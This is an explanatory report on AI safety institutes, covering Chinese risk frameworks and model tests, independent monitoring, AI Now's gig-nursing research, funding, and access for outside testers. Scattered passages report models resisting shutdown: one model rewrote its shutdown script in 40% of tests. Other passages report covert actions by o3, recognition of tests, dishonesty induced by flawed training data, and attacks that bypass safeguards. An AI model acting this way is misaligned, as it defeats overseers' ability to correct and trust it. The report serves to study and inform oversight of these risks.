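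If the open version is yellow, the company could let vetted researchers use it first and release the weights later or not at all. If it is red, the company should suspend the release. If assessors discover only after the release that it is red, the company can't take it back, and defence is left to others, such as the sites that host copies.

Resilience is the hardest factor to apply, because a model released in China can be used in a country where nobody screens DNA orders. A cautious company would have to plan for the least prepared country, but the framework doesn't require this.

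Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable safeguards for open-weight models. They are much less confident in unlearning, the method the Center for AI Safety tested with WMDP, and cite a study in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

They leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks, saying there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. That is hard to accept entirely, because a company can shut down an agent on its own servers but not copies on other people's computers. An open-weight agent also would not have to steal its own weights to spread.

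Z.AI has applied part of this approach to its model GLM-5.3. In August 2026, citing dual-use risks, it let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

### The laboratory's own tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas, from cyberattacks to self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

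Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, eight of them Chinese, in an update also called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. None was the laboratory's own, which avoids a conflict of interest but means readers can't compare its models with the rest. The update covers five of the seven areas, and biological and chemical risks are not among them.

In hacking challenges, models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. When a first attempt failed, they rarely found the fault or changed their approach. The report came out in February 2026, and this finding was out of date by April, when Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack.

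The results on deception matter more for open-weight models. When only 1% to 5% of the training examples were flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. Someone who adapts an open-weight model with carelessly chosen data could therefore make it less honest without meaning to.

To study persuasion, Liu and colleagues measured how far models could shift the opinions of other models. This is much cheaper than AISI's experiments with tens of thousands of people, but models' opinions may not shift for the same reasons as people's. The researchers also trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the shifts by up to 62% without harming general ability. This training could help protect AI agents that negotiate with other agents, but it would not protect human voters.

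They also found that agents can learn unsafe shortcuts from their own experience as they build up memories and tools. Reminding these agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Reminders had mixed results in CheatBench too, so developers should not rely on them alone.

### Concordia's monitoring

Concordia runs a platform that tracks frontier models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduced the platform's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025. The report assessed models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia runs the same tests on every company's models, which avoids the problem of each developer choosing its own tests for its own reports.

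Its risk index rose in that first report, with clear differences between model families. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. In July 2026 Concordia launched a new version of the platform and reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold. Some of that rise may come from changes to the platform, since METR's estimates for the same models also changed when it revised its tasks.

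Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the most detailed results for one company. DeepSeek commissioned the study for a fee agreed in advance, but could not change or block the findings. Concordia compared the August version of the model with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

DeepSeek's model was less dangerous than the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested, Concordia's usual four plus harmful manipulation. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology benchmarks it scored higher than human experts, or at least higher than the human baselines.

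The model's safeguards were weaker than its modest abilities might suggest. Attacks adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, recovered 18 to 47 points. With these guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them.

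In tests of whether it would allow itself to be shut down, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting these results because the model often identified the scenario as a test.

Concordia tested the model only through DeepSeek's interface, as an ordinary customer would. In the same month, Tse and colleagues wrote that testers of open-weight models need full access to the weights and should retrain a model to find out how much harm it could do. The DeepSeek assessment did not meet that standard, so it may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the model. Its results were still unflattering, which suggests that Concordia was free to publish what it found.

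### Priorities in China and the West

The Chinese and Western institutes largely agree on catastrophic risks. The laboratory uses American benchmarks, and the framework's definition of loss of control shares the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" with the *International AI Safety Report*. Both groups worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive their testers. The Chinese government's statements cover these risks less consistently. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one white paper had sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues but mentioned risks from AI only for chemicals, though government bodies have raised AI's biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

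The biggest difference is that the Chinese state also applies the word "safety" to political stability. The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese regulator could therefore consider a chatbot unsafe for accurately describing the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, while many people elsewhere would call it censorship if the chatbot refused to.

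According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote that the Chinese government's framework aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that some of what the state means by safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

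This is a good reason to ask what a Chinese "safety score" measures, but it is a weaker objection to the work described here, because none of the laboratory's seven test areas or Concordia's five covers politically forbidden speech. Researchers elsewhere can use the results on hacking or shutdown without accepting the Chinese state's view of censorship.

The other large difference is that most leading American companies keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies have released the weights of many of theirs. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping described a rare chance to promote open-source AI, although The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes that he also warned about how AI was advancing. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable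 risk. Open models win users and goodwill abroad, so stricter thresholds would do political as well as commercial harm.

### How far the work binds developers

No developer has to follow the laboratory's framework, which is meant as an example for others to adopt. The government's own framework, which the national standards committee TC260 prepares under the direction of China's internet regulator, is also guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the regulator has kept its influence by updating this document every year while avoiding new binding laws, and that academic debate seems to have had little effect on policy. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

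Few developers have published evidence of testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for only 31 (3.6%), and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count includes many older models, and companies may have tested more in private, though people deciding whether to download a model can't use unpublished results. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety survey, but neither did xAI or Mistral, which are based outside China, as Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

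Even so, official concern has grown. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. It also calls promoting innovation the first priority. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

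Optimists take such statements seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements going back to 2023, when China's foreign ministry supported talks at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and a co-founder of Z.AI, Tang Jie, have spoken publicly about safety evaluation. Sceptics can answer that such statements are easy to make and that calls for global rules also suit a country trying to catch up with a rival.

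Companies' actions are better evidence than statements by officials or executives. Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and DeepSeek paid for an assessment that it could not censor. Both companies acted voluntarily, and no rule requires other developers to do the same. The November plans could change this if the new laws make the standards compulsory and require testing before a company releases a model's weights.

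## The AI Now Institute and harms already happening

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in New York in 2017. It takes no money from companies. Its researchers mostly study the companies that sell AI and the people who live or work with it. The institute believes AI is heading toward commercial surveillance, power in the hands of very few companies, and little public accountability, and it wants to change that direction. It also works on jobs, public services, data centres and military uses of commercial models, including targeting.

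Two other institutes have a similar outlook. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in London in 2018, does more than AI Now to find out what the public wants. In 2020, it brought together about 50 people to learn about facial recognition and similar technologies and recommend rules for their use. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) describes the institute as a group of academics, activists and engineers. The institute goes further than AI Now in letting affected people do the research. In one project, workers who label data for AI companies investigate their own workplaces.

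### A report on gig nursing

AI Now combines policy analysis with documented cases and interviews. AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2026) is a good example. It examines apps such as ShiftKey, Clipboard Health and CareRev, through which American hospitals and nursing homes hire nurses for single shifts. A typical shift works like this:

1. A nurse uploads her documents and browses the available shifts.
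2. Software sets or recommends the pay. On some apps, nurses bid against each other.
3. The software picks a nurse and notifies her and the facility.
4. She clocks in and out on her phone, and the platform arranges her pay.
5. The software turns her record, including shifts she cancelled or declined, into scores that affect which shifts and rates she gets next.

Managers like this system because it lets them raise pay only where they are short of staff. One administrator said without it they would probably have to offer more to everyone who picked up a shift. Nurses get more choice over when they work, which many of them want. But two nurses in the same city with the same preferences may see different rates, and fees and unpaid time on the app can push their earnings below the minimum wage. A worker quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Primer on Gig Nursing* (2026) said she had nobody to talk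 to when she needed help on a shift.

The main finding is that since 2022, lawmakers in at least 17 states have drafted, proposed or passed bills that treat the platforms as something other than staffing agencies. Eight more states already exempt platform work from some laws. Some of the bills would exempt the platforms from worker-protection laws, and others would exempt them from rules for staffing agencies, such as having to report what they charge and pay. Five of the ten most prominent platforms have lobbied for such changes. The ten have raised nearly $1.4 billion from investors.

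A Wisconsin state senator defended one bill by comparing the platforms to an online bulletin board. AI Now replies that a bulletin board does not vet workers, score them, set their pay or collect fees. The reply is convincing, and it matters because the comparison is the justification for the exemption.

The legislative research is the strongest part of the report because anyone can check the bills and hearings it cites. The evidence on patients is weaker. AI Now cites research linking private-equity investment in nursing homes to higher death rates, but investing in a staffing app differs from buying a nursing home. Fortune (2026) adds that nobody knows how many nurses do gig work, so it is hard to compare their error rate with that of permanent staff.

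Bansal (2026) reports in *Gig Work Is Invading Nursing Homes. The Risks Can Be Deadly* that in May 2022, a nurse who had picked up a shift through ShiftKey gave 93-year-old Emma Lewis insulin meant for her roommate. Lewis died twelve days later. The nurse did not know either woman and had received no orientation at the nursing home. CSET's test for an AI harm would probably exclude this case, because a nurse booked over the phone could have made the same mistake. But the case supports AI Now's view that researchers should examine how a company organises work around its software as well as whether the software makes errors.

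AI Now's Katie Wells testified about this research to a House subcommittee in June 2026. In *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*, she told Bansal that AI currently threatens the quality of care jobs more than their number. The app companies did not respond to Bansal's requests for comment on the report. New York rejected the gig model in 2025, according to *Nurses Sound Alarm as 'Uber for Nursing' Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare*, so AI Now's 2026 report could not have caused that decision.

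In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) look at AI in hospitals. They held focus groups in which nurses identified the AI tools they use, then studied three of the tools in depth: a scheduling system, a patient monitor and a charting program. They found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible if a tool makes a mistake. In one story, assembled from several nurses' experiences, a nurse spends a week looking for someone who can override the AI that scheduled her shift. A benchmark of the scheduler's accuracy would miss this problem. Focus groups can find such problems but cannot show how common they are.

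### Rules before the harm

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle claims by most US states that it had deliberately made its products addictive to children. AI Now's co-director Amba Kak responded that governments cannot rely on fines and lawsuits after the harm has happened, and that they need rules that address the business model (Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026)).

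AI Now set out many of the rules it wants in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), which it wrote with two other advocacy groups. The paper proposes using competition law to stop the largest cloud companies from also owning large commercial AI products. Companies would be liable for harm from their generative AI and could not freely reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Governments would ban some uses of AI, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to use AI responsibly, because a regulator only has to establish whether a company is using AI in a banned way.

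Each remedy addresses only part of the nursing problem. In 2025 AI Now co-wrote a proposal to ban companies from using personal data to set individual wages and prices. This could stop an app from paying two nurses differently because of what it knows about them, but it would not make a nursing home train a nurse before her first shift. Making the platform or the nursing home liable as her employer would give that company a reason to train her, and AI Now objects to some of the state bills because they would remove this liability from both.

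AI Now also helps communities refuse new data centres. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) opposes a bill that it says would override local powers over data centres in return for "token" protection for electricity customers. The statement overstates the evidence when it says that voters rejected the AI build-out in the November midterms. An analysis by the newsletter Transformer found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

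### The case against focusing on catastrophe

AI Now's disagreement with institutes such as the Center for AI Safety is partly about evidence. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, considers claims about extinction unsubstantiated. But she and other critics also argue that the focus on catastrophe does harm. Their argument has four premises:

1. Public and political attention is limited.
2. Speculative risks draw attention away from harms that are already happening.
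3. AI companies gain from this.
4. The language of security and arms races weakens established safety standards.

The premises do not all depend on each other. For instance, companies could gain from talk of extinction even if the public kept worrying about bias, and safety standards could weaken for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### Whether people are distracted

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the second premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate harms such as bias, or emphasised AI's benefits. They then said how worried they were about different risks.

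The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, so that talk of extinction leaves less for present harms.

The experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, so they do not show what years of news coverage might do. They also did not test how governments, newspapers or funders divide their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms less visible.

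Institutions have limited staff and budgets, so the first premise is stronger for them than for the public. But when Britain and the United States dropped bias from their AI institutes' work in 2025, they cited security, not the risk of extinction. People on both sides of the dispute had reason to object. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on catastrophic risk, called the British change a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

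Experts' concerns are spread across many risks rather than split neatly between two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three areas of AI risk worried them most over the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts) and the centralisation of power (23.5%), which is AI Now's main concern.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. If AI weakened public trust in health authorities, for example, people might ignore warnings about an engineered virus. Where such links are real, work on present harms also reduces catastrophic risks, and attention to one takes less away from the other. The paper proposes ways this could happen but does not estimate how likely they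 are.

### Whether companies gain

Talk of extinction may help AI companies by making their products sound powerful and by shifting debate from what they sell today to what they might build later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the investment boom: ChatGPT attracted investors, and rapid development then made people more worried about existential risk. Even if the worry did bring in money, that would not prove it distracted anyone from present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could be a distraction.

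A dispute in 2026 also counts against the premise. Anthropic, which talks about catastrophic risk more than most companies, refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for every "lawful purpose", according to Just Security. It wanted to keep contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March, the Trump administration declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill, but it lost a very large customer. Surveillance and weapons are among AI Now's concerns, so the dispute also shows that a company can care about both kinds of harm.

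Companies have a clearer interest in talk of a race with China than in warnings of extinction, because a race gives governments a reason to buy AI quickly and regulate it lightly. The two arguments often conflict. For example, in a 2025 speech against slowing AI down, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

### Whether safety standards are getting weaker

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the most technical part of the argument. It starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should calculate a risk and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

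Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular systems. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), sets how often a safety system may fail when someone needs it. The last column of the table gives a standard estimate of how many tests in a row the system would have to pass to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit.

| Level | Highest failure rate allowed | Tests in a row without a failure |
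|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use the terms of this tradition without its rigour. A traditional safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific place. AI companies instead make general claims in their frameworks, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a failure rate or defining the catastrophe. General benchmarks also fail to show that a system is safe for a specific use. Aviation regulators, by comparison, approve a particular aircraft design and would not accept high scores on unrelated tests as evidence that it can fly.

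This criticism is strong where people already know what a system is for. An army that wants a language model to translate intercepted calls can measure how often it mistranslates them and decide whether that is acceptable. By SIL standards, even the best results on scheming look modest. o3 still took covert actions in 0.4% of tests after Apollo Research and OpenAI trained it not to. If each covert action counted as a failure, the model would meet SIL 2 but not SIL 3.

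The traditional method is less useful for loss of control, because it relies on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Unlike brakes, recent models often recognise when they are being tested, and 30,000 successful tests prove little if the model recognised them all. The defence think tank CNAS (2026) also argues that misalignment differs from unreliability. Misalignment can arise in training without an attacker and may get worse as models become more capable.

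In their 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West treated dangerous capabilities and autonomous misbehaviour as largely speculative, but agents have since broken into real companies. These incidents also support part of their case. According to AI Now's summary of his comments to the *New York Times*, the institute's Boyan Milanov blames companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice. Tighter control of internet access would have prevented the attack in AISI's July test.

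The claim that catastrophic-risk institutes want to speed up military AI is much weaker. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts military competition, but in 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues demanded evidence of safety close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want.

### How likely a catastrophe is

If a catastrophe were almost impossible, AI Now would have a good case for ignoring it. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts for their estimates and in September 2026 began publishing forecasts by AI models as well. Both sets of forecasts concern events that kill at least 10% of the world's population. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives these probabilities that AI will cause one:

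| By the end of | Experts (%) | AI models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| 2050 | 2 | 6 |
| 2100 | 5 | 12.3 |

The experts answered a similar but not identical question to the models' in May and June 2026. The models' figure is the median of four forecasts, which for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The models also forecast greater danger from faster progress. Under the assumption that AI would improve more over the next six months than each model had predicted, the forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

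One of the models matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026, which is some reason to take the models seriously. But forecasters can check their answers to ordinary questions within months, and nobody has a record of predicting global catastrophes. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, the experts' 0.3% and the models' 0.47% will both look reasonable. The four models are also less independent than four experts would be, because two come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI.

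Even so, Starr's limit gives a sense of what the numbers would mean if they were right. A person's average yearly risk of dying in such a catastrophe is roughly:

risk = chance of catastrophe × share of people killed ÷ number of years

For the experts' 2050 forecast, this is 0.02 × 0.1 ÷ 24.5, or about 80 deaths a year per million people. The models' forecast gives about 250. Starr's upper limit for nuclear power was 100, so the experts' figure is just below it and the models' figure is well above it. Both figures are minimums, because a catastrophe could kill more than 10% of people. By the kind of standard that Khlaaf and Myers West want to restore, the risk is too large to dismiss as speculation, although the estimates depend on forecasts that nobody can verify.

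A funder cannot decide how much to spend on each kind of harm from the numbers alone, because the decision also depends on how much a given project would reduce the risk. A campaign might change a state's nursing law within a year, while a study of loss of control might make no difference, or might help prevent an enormous disaster. Forecasts of deaths also leave out much of what AI Now studies, such as low pay, discrimination and the loss of democratic control over technology. People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh those harms against a small chance of catastrophe.

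Forecasts that compare policies would be more useful for setting priorities. For example, if forecasters expected a law to halve the chance of catastrophe, a funder could at least compare the cost of campaigning for it with the cost of preventing other harms. The white paper behind the AI forecasts includes some preliminary forecasts of this kind.

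## Money, access to models and power to enforce

The institutes depend on funders, and those that test unreleased models also depend on AI companies for access. The table compares six institutes, none of which can force a company to act on their findings.

| Institute | Money from AI companies | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Fees, and a grant from the OpenAI Foundation | By agreement |
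| METR | None for its review of Claude Mythos 5.2 | By agreement, with some internal company records |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Contributions to its Alignment Project | By agreement |
| Concordia AI | A fee from DeepSeek | None for its DeepSeek study |
| RAND | Under 1% of revenue from the whole private sector | None for its study of model theft, which used interviews |
| AI Now Institute | None | Not needed for its work on nursing |

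AI Now is the institute most independent from AI companies, partly because its methods need little from them. METR could not do much of its work without access to their models. Refusing payment therefore only partly protects METR's independence, since a company could still stop giving it access.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on AI safety at some 70 technical organisations, and 500 at 49 others that work on policy, campaigning and similar tasks. Its author found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated their staff numbers. The author's estimate for 2022 was 400 people in all, which implies growth of about 40% a year, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

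These figures are rough. One version of the list counts Apart Research twice and includes teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but leaves out RAND, SIPRI, SecureBio and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It puts AISI at 75 people, whereas Britain's AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that AISI had over a hundred technical experts. AISI may have grown between the two counts. Readers of the post also objected that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, so the true number is probably higher.

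### Who pays for the research

Governments fund AISI, the US testing centre and most of RAND. Much of the private money comes from people who made fortunes in technology. The table shows roughly how much some of the largest private funders give to AI safety, as estimated in mid-2026 from public information.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
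| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of total funding in 2025, counting some smaller funders in the total. Its share is forecast to fall to about 56% in 2026. Both percentages are approximate because some funders pass on money from others, and the estimates count that money twice.

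When one funder is this large, its view of which risks matter can become the field's view, even if it never interferes with a study. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research rather than by inviting applications, so it may overlook an institute with unfamiliar priorities. Researchers who want a grant also have a reason to choose subjects it is known to care about.

One reply is that funders want different things. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, while Schmidt Sciences spends more on advancing AI and its benefits than on safety. Macroscopic Ventures pays for work on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them. Another reply is that institutes publish results that do not suit their funders. Two philanthropies concerned about AI helping novices in a laboratory funded the trial that found no significant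 benefit.

Publication is a good defence against biased findings, but it does less to stop funders from influencing which questions get studied, because unfunded studies produce no results to publish. New funders should help to widen the range of questions, though the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI. Government funding also biases the choice of questions. Britain and the United States, for example, dropped work on discrimination from their institutes.

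### What testers can see, and for how long

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, includes a survey on how they work with outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta said that outsiders had tested their leading model before its release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests. The answers cover models from the first half of 2026, such as GPT-5.5, and terms may have changed since.

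The longest continuous access outside testers had before release at OpenAI and Google DeepMind was between two and three weeks. That is enough time to run benchmarks, set tasks for agents and have experts question a model, but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which the participants' work alone took eight weeks. OpenAI said that outside tests finished only after many of its own staff had begun using the model, so a warning would have come too late for the first weeks of internal use.

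OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version without refusal training or filters, and Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each test. None of the three reported letting testers retrain the model or examine its internal activations. Retraining would show how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Activations might show that a model had detected a test even when this didn't appear in its written reasoning.

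All three companies also limited how many requests testers could make, though the limits were higher than those for ordinary customers. These limits make rare failures harder to find. If a trick gets past the safeguards once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who can make only 500 has a 39% chance of seeing it work.

Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from tests done before a model's release, but not from their own tests of the released model. Anthropic allows publication after a review that may remove material. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of the findings and has the final say on it. Outsiders cannot know what a company's summary leaves out, though companies have legitimate secrets to protect, and METR has said that it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI reviewed one of its reports.

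**Payment.** OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some testers and say that the payment never depends on the results. OpenAI listed METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to it apart from free use of its models, but did not include Apollo Research, SecureBio or the security firm Irregular. The Index's reviewers thought that payment limited testers' independence. Even when the fee is fixed, a tester who wants to be hired again has a reason not to annoy the client. Testers who refuse fees have to find donors instead.

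The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent testers assess their models for the most serious risks. Companies must give the testers adequate time, information and access, such as access to a model's activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The requirement doesn't apply if a model has already been shown to be comparably safe, or if the company cannot find suitable testers after reasonable efforts.

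### Whether companies follow the advice

The Future of Life Institute publishes its Index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The evidence suggests that companies have adopted the institutes' recommendations very unevenly:

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 5 |
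| Reported outside tests of the leading model before release | 4 |
| Published a whistleblowing policy | 2 |
| Reported an uplift trial with people for the leading model | 0 |
| Reported an independent review of their own safety evaluations | 0 |

The zero for uplift trials is a little harsh, since Anthropic had run them on the previous version of its model. Institutes have also had some influence on the frameworks. Google DeepMind's, for example, uses RAND's security levels. But companies have mostly accepted advice that leaves the final decision with them. The frameworks rarely give numerical thresholds, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

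The 37 indicators fall into six domains. Each reviewer graded the domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade. The table shows the overall grade and the grades for two of the domains. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

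| Company | Overall | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

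The Index's text gives OpenAI a C+, but a C fits its own scale, on which C+ starts at 2.3.

Anthropic leads partly because it scored B+ for sharing information, which counts as much towards the total as existential safety. Averaging only the letter grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety keeps the top three in the same order but cuts Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind by about half.

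The method's main weakness is that it relies on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify their claims or always tell poor practice from poor transparency. It could not assess how well companies protect model weights because they publish so little about it. xAI's grade fell from D to F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, so the missing response may explain part of the decline. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

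The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning body. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised. These are only two of the 37 indicators, and the outside reviewers limit the institute's influence, but both indicators favour companies that cooperate with it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The Index is more reliable for the wide gap between the top three and bottom three companies than for small differences between companies ranked next to each other.

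### The Illinois audits

Some governments are replacing voluntary commitments with legal duties. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will also require these developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met the law's requirements for their safety frameworks.

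According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, the company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the outcome of the audit. The auditor must have access to people with expertise in frontier model safety. The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

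This gives an auditor a right to evidence that METR and other testers now have to negotiate for. But the audit examines whether a company followed its own framework, and a weak framework is easier to follow. If a company promises extra safeguards for any model that gives novices "significant" help with a biological weapon, an auditor can check that it ran the tests and that the right executive signed the decision. But if the model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 8%, the auditor could hardly call the promise broken unless the company had defined "significant". The audits will be much more useful if companies adopt the numerical thresholds that the Index's reviewers want.

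### The proposed British testing powers

AISI has no legal right to examine a model. *Guardrails for growth*, a parliamentary report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of powers to demand access, verify companies' claims and stop a release.

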